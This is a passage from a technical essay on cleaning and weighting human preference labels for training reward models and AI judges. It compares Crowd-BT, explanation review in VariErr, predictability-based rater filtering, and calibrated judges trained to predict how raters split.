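Dawid–Skene works item by item, so it needs several labels on each item. Preference datasets often have only one per comparison. Chen and colleagues instead added a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model, and called the result Crowd-BT. Let P be the usual Bradley-Terry probability that response A beats response B, and ρ the chance that a particular rater agrees with the true preference. The probability that this rater picks A is

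ρP + (1 − ρ)(1 − P)

With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary model, and with ρ = 0.5 the probability is always one half, so the rater's labels have no effect on the scores. A rater with commitment η has ρ = (1 + η)/2. The necklace comparison had P = 0.73, so a rater who is careful half the time (η = 0.5, ρ = 0.75) would pick the long answer with probability 0.62.

The program first fits the scores as if every rater were perfect. It then holds the scores fixed and estimates each rater's ρ, and it alternates between fitting the scores and estimating ρ until both stop changing. If many raters may be careless, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from each rater's accuracy on a few gold pairs, so a gold test can be used to set a rater's starting weight rather than to exclude raters.

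Chen and colleagues found that modelling rater quality improved rankings on real data. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes the plain Bradley-Terry model as performing badly when workers vary in reliability. The approach remains in use. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops a Bayesian version with a quality parameter for each rater. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes Crowd-BT in a comparison of methods that each return one consensus score per item.

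On contested comparisons, Crowd-BT can reverse a minority's votes. Suppose every comparison in a job is between a detailed answer and a short one, and the majority picks the detailed one 80% of the time while the minority picks it 20% of the time. The model fits both groups exactly with P = 0.8, ρ = 1 for the majority and ρ = 0 for the minority. Chen and colleagues associate a ρ near 0 with "malicious or poorly informed" raters, and the model corrects for them by reversing their labels, so a careful vote for the short answer counts as evidence for the detailed one.

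The fitted score difference is at least 1.39 in this example. With a minority of 20%, the difference is 0.75 when everyone is treated equally and 0.99 when the gold test with five contested items is used to exclude people. So weighting can exaggerate the majority's preference more than exclusion does. The data would fit just as well if the roles were swapped and the majority were marked as malicious. The program treats the larger group as reliable because it starts from the assumption that everyone is.

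Real jobs also contain clear comparisons, which raise minority raters' estimated reliability, so their answers would usually get less weight rather than be reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues object more generally that extra noise parameters group together responses that need different treatment, such as guesses and settled minority views.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater's reasons can help distinguish a mistake from a different view. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge 500 pairs of sentences. They decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left it open, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and marked whether each made sense for its label.

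The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation. In one example, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether inserts can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text left this open because it gave no maximum price, and everyone accepted their explanations. One answered "true" and one "false", but both later rejected their own explanations, so both labels counted as errors. Two other annotators still accepted the explanation for "false", so a rule based on peer review would have kept that label.

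| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels per item | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their authors still accepted | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those at least two colleagues accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The rise to 0.50 is more informative, because annotators withdrew their own labels and many disagreements remained. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, since deleting the labels colleagues reject leaves the ones they agree with. Colleagues also rejected 92 explanations for "left open" that the annotators who wrote them still accepted. For preference data, reviewers should therefore judge something narrower than whether they agree, such as whether the reason describes the two responses accurately. "The short one leaves the choice to the wearer" is an accurate reason for choosing the short necklace answer, even if a reviewer prefers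 the long one.

Reading the explanations also identified errors better than counting votes did. About 15% of the labels were errors by the researchers' definition. Errors made up 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes from 100 crowd workers, compared with 47 of the 100 labels with the least support from the three colleagues who read the explanations. The colleagues had more training than the crowd workers, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 read the same explanations and found 46 errors in its 100 most suspicious labels, so a language model could take over some of the reviewing.

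Each annotator spent about 26 hours labeling and explaining and another 15 hours reviewing, which comes to almost five minutes per item. The method can also miss bad annotations, because someone who consistently misreads the instructions will probably accept their own explanation a month later, and a guesser can make up a plausible reason or have a chatbot write one. Annotators who read their colleagues' explanations may also give up a minority view because it is unpopular. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the method only on this English sentence task, not on preferences.

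### Testing whether there is one answer

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* uses the VariErr data to test whether a task has one shared answer or several. The test breaks down the variation in reviewers' verdicts on the authors' explanations by item, person and pairing, as described earlier. If items account for most of the variation, people are probably aiming at the same answer and finding some items hard. If authors and pairings account for most of it, people may be applying different standards. A developer could run the same test before choosing a weighting model.

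The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for reviewers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors. The paper concludes that the task is closer to having several valid answers. That conclusion is generous, because the reviewer variance may only mean that some reviewers are stricter than others, and the pairing variance is a quarter of the item variance. The study also included only four people. The paper acknowledges that two annotators might agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

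Its comparison of two definitions of error is more persuasive. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotators' own labels to identify the ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on those items, so annotators often stood by their labels even when they disagreed with each other.

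### Judging raters by their own standard or their group's

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) check whether each rater's labels follow a pattern, whatever the pattern is. They show a language model ten of a rater's labels, have it predict the rest, and remove the rater if the predictions are poor. They then combine the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so that no group's view of what is offensive replaces another's.

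The team tested the method on two collections of online comments and compared it with CrowdTruth, the agreement-based filter described earlier. After each filter, a language model predicted each political group's combined labels. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
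|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Republicans | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Independents | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The gains on VOICED are large, but the method selects raters whose labels a language model can predict and then measures success by how well the same model predicts them. It also removed about 30% of the raters in Toxicity Ratings and 45% in VOICED, far above the 5% limit that Fleisig and colleagues recommend for filters based on labels alone. In Toxicity Ratings, each set of 20 comments went to five people, and anyone who labeled only one set had just ten labels left for the test, too few to measure predictability well.

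The two filters flag different people, so being hard to predict is not the same as disagreeing with others. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of raters on both lists by the number on either. Lists made with different language models had an overlap of at least 0.60, but their overlap with CrowdTruth's list was at most 0.40, and only 0.16 to 0.20 on VOICED. If each list contained half the raters, chance would produce an overlap of about 0.33.

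A rater with an unusual view could still fail if the language model can't infer that view from ten examples. A rater who labels every comment offensive would be easy to predict and so could pass. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from inconsistency.

Another option is to estimate reliability within a group from the start. In the earlier weighting example, the careful rater who likes short answers matched the overall majority 62% of the time. The same rater would match other people who like short answers 90% of the time on clear comparisons and 80% on contested ones, or 86% overall. That is the same as for careful raters in the majority, while the majority rater who guesses half the time stays at 68%.

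The calculation works because the groups are defined by taste. Political or demographic groups may contain as much disagreement as the whole pool. Grouping raters by their past choices would reflect taste better, but it requires many labels per person and can group people who share a shortcut rather than a view. For example, raters who always choose the longer response would agree with each other very well. Labels from raters who disagree with their own group would still count for less.

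### Keeping the spread of preferences

The methods so far help a developer decide how much to trust each label, but the developer also has to decide whom to recruit and how to use the labels that remain. Ali and colleagues set targets for gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country when they recruited raters, and used attention checks to screen for carelessness. Conservatives, older people and gender minorities were still underrepresented.

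Quotas also miss much of the variation among raters. Within single groups, such as women or liberals, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44. Filling a quota for conservatives doesn't ensure that a dataset also includes people who like short answers.

A project can keep every rater's label and also record how strongly each rater felt. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. They made the yes-or-no version by dropping neutral answers, so some of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

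Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each response. Their best method needs only one label per comparison. The judge states a probability p that B is better, and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. The judge then earns a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 68% of people prefer B to A. Over many such comparisons, a judge that always predicts 100% for B scores 0.68 on average, one that predicts 50% scores 0.75, and one that predicts 68% scores 0.78, the highest possible average. The judge therefore has an incentive to report the split, even though each label records only a choice of A or B.

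The researchers compared this method, trained on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, with ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. They also compared it with temperature scaling, which adjusts an untrained judge's confidence with a single number. For the Gemma model:

| Training | Mean squared error | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 81% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% |
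| 5,000 comparisons, ten labels each | 0.097 | 83% |
| 50,000 comparisons, one label each | 0.076 | 87% |

The last row has the lowest error, but 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, compared with 29 for temperature scaling. Some of that error comes from noise in the targets, because the team estimated each target from ten labels. When the team swapped the order of the responses, the trained judge gave a consistent verdict in 89% of cases, compared with 80% for the untrained judge.

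The preferences in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judge learned a simulated population's views. On 1,000 comparisons labeled by three human experts, the judge matched the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence that the training carries over to real people's choices, but matching a majority doesn't show that the judge can predict how people's preferences will split.

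An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every label also learns how raters split between two responses, because its loss is lowest when the probability it predicts for each response equals the share of raters who chose it. Developers lose this information mainly when they reduce the labels to a majority vote before training. But neither this model nor one trained to predict the distribution of labels can distinguish a split caused by guessing from one caused by differing tastes. If raters strongly prefer a detailed answer to a brief one but some of them guess, a model that predicts the labels accurately will overstate support for the brief answer. Training on distributions makes quality control more important, because it preserves careless labels along with minority views.

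### Costs and blind spots

| Method | Main cost | Guessing | Misreading | Different values | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold test of checkable questions, audited by group | About 11,000 judgments for 100 items | Detects | Detects some | Does not penalize | Guessing on matters of taste |
| Dawid–Skene or Crowd-BT | Several labels per item, or many per rater | Detects | Detects if uncommon | Mistakes for unreliability | Errors that most raters share |
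| Reasons and later review | About 5 minutes per item and rater | Often detects | Detects if the rater notices | Detects | Invented reasons, stable misreadings |
| Predicting a rater's own labels | Computing, and well over 20 labels per rater | Detects | Misses if consistent | Keeps if predictable | Fixed habits |
| Reliability within groups | Many labels per rater, to form groups | Detects | Misses if the group shares it | Keeps between groups | Dissent within a group |
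| Quotas and distributions | Recruitment and storage | Misses | Misses | Keeps | Careless labels of every kind |

Combining methods can cover some of the gaps in each. For example, a developer could ask for a one-sentence reason on every gold comparison but review only the reasons from raters who fall below the cutoff. In the earlier example with five contested items, 121 of 1,000 careful applicants failed, each with at least six answers that contradicted the key. The VariErr annotators took about 28 seconds to review an explanation. At that pace, three reviewers could each read six reasons from all 121 people in about 17 hours combined, though model responses take longer to read than VariErr's short texts. The applicants would do most of the work, since each would need about an hour to label and explain 20 items.
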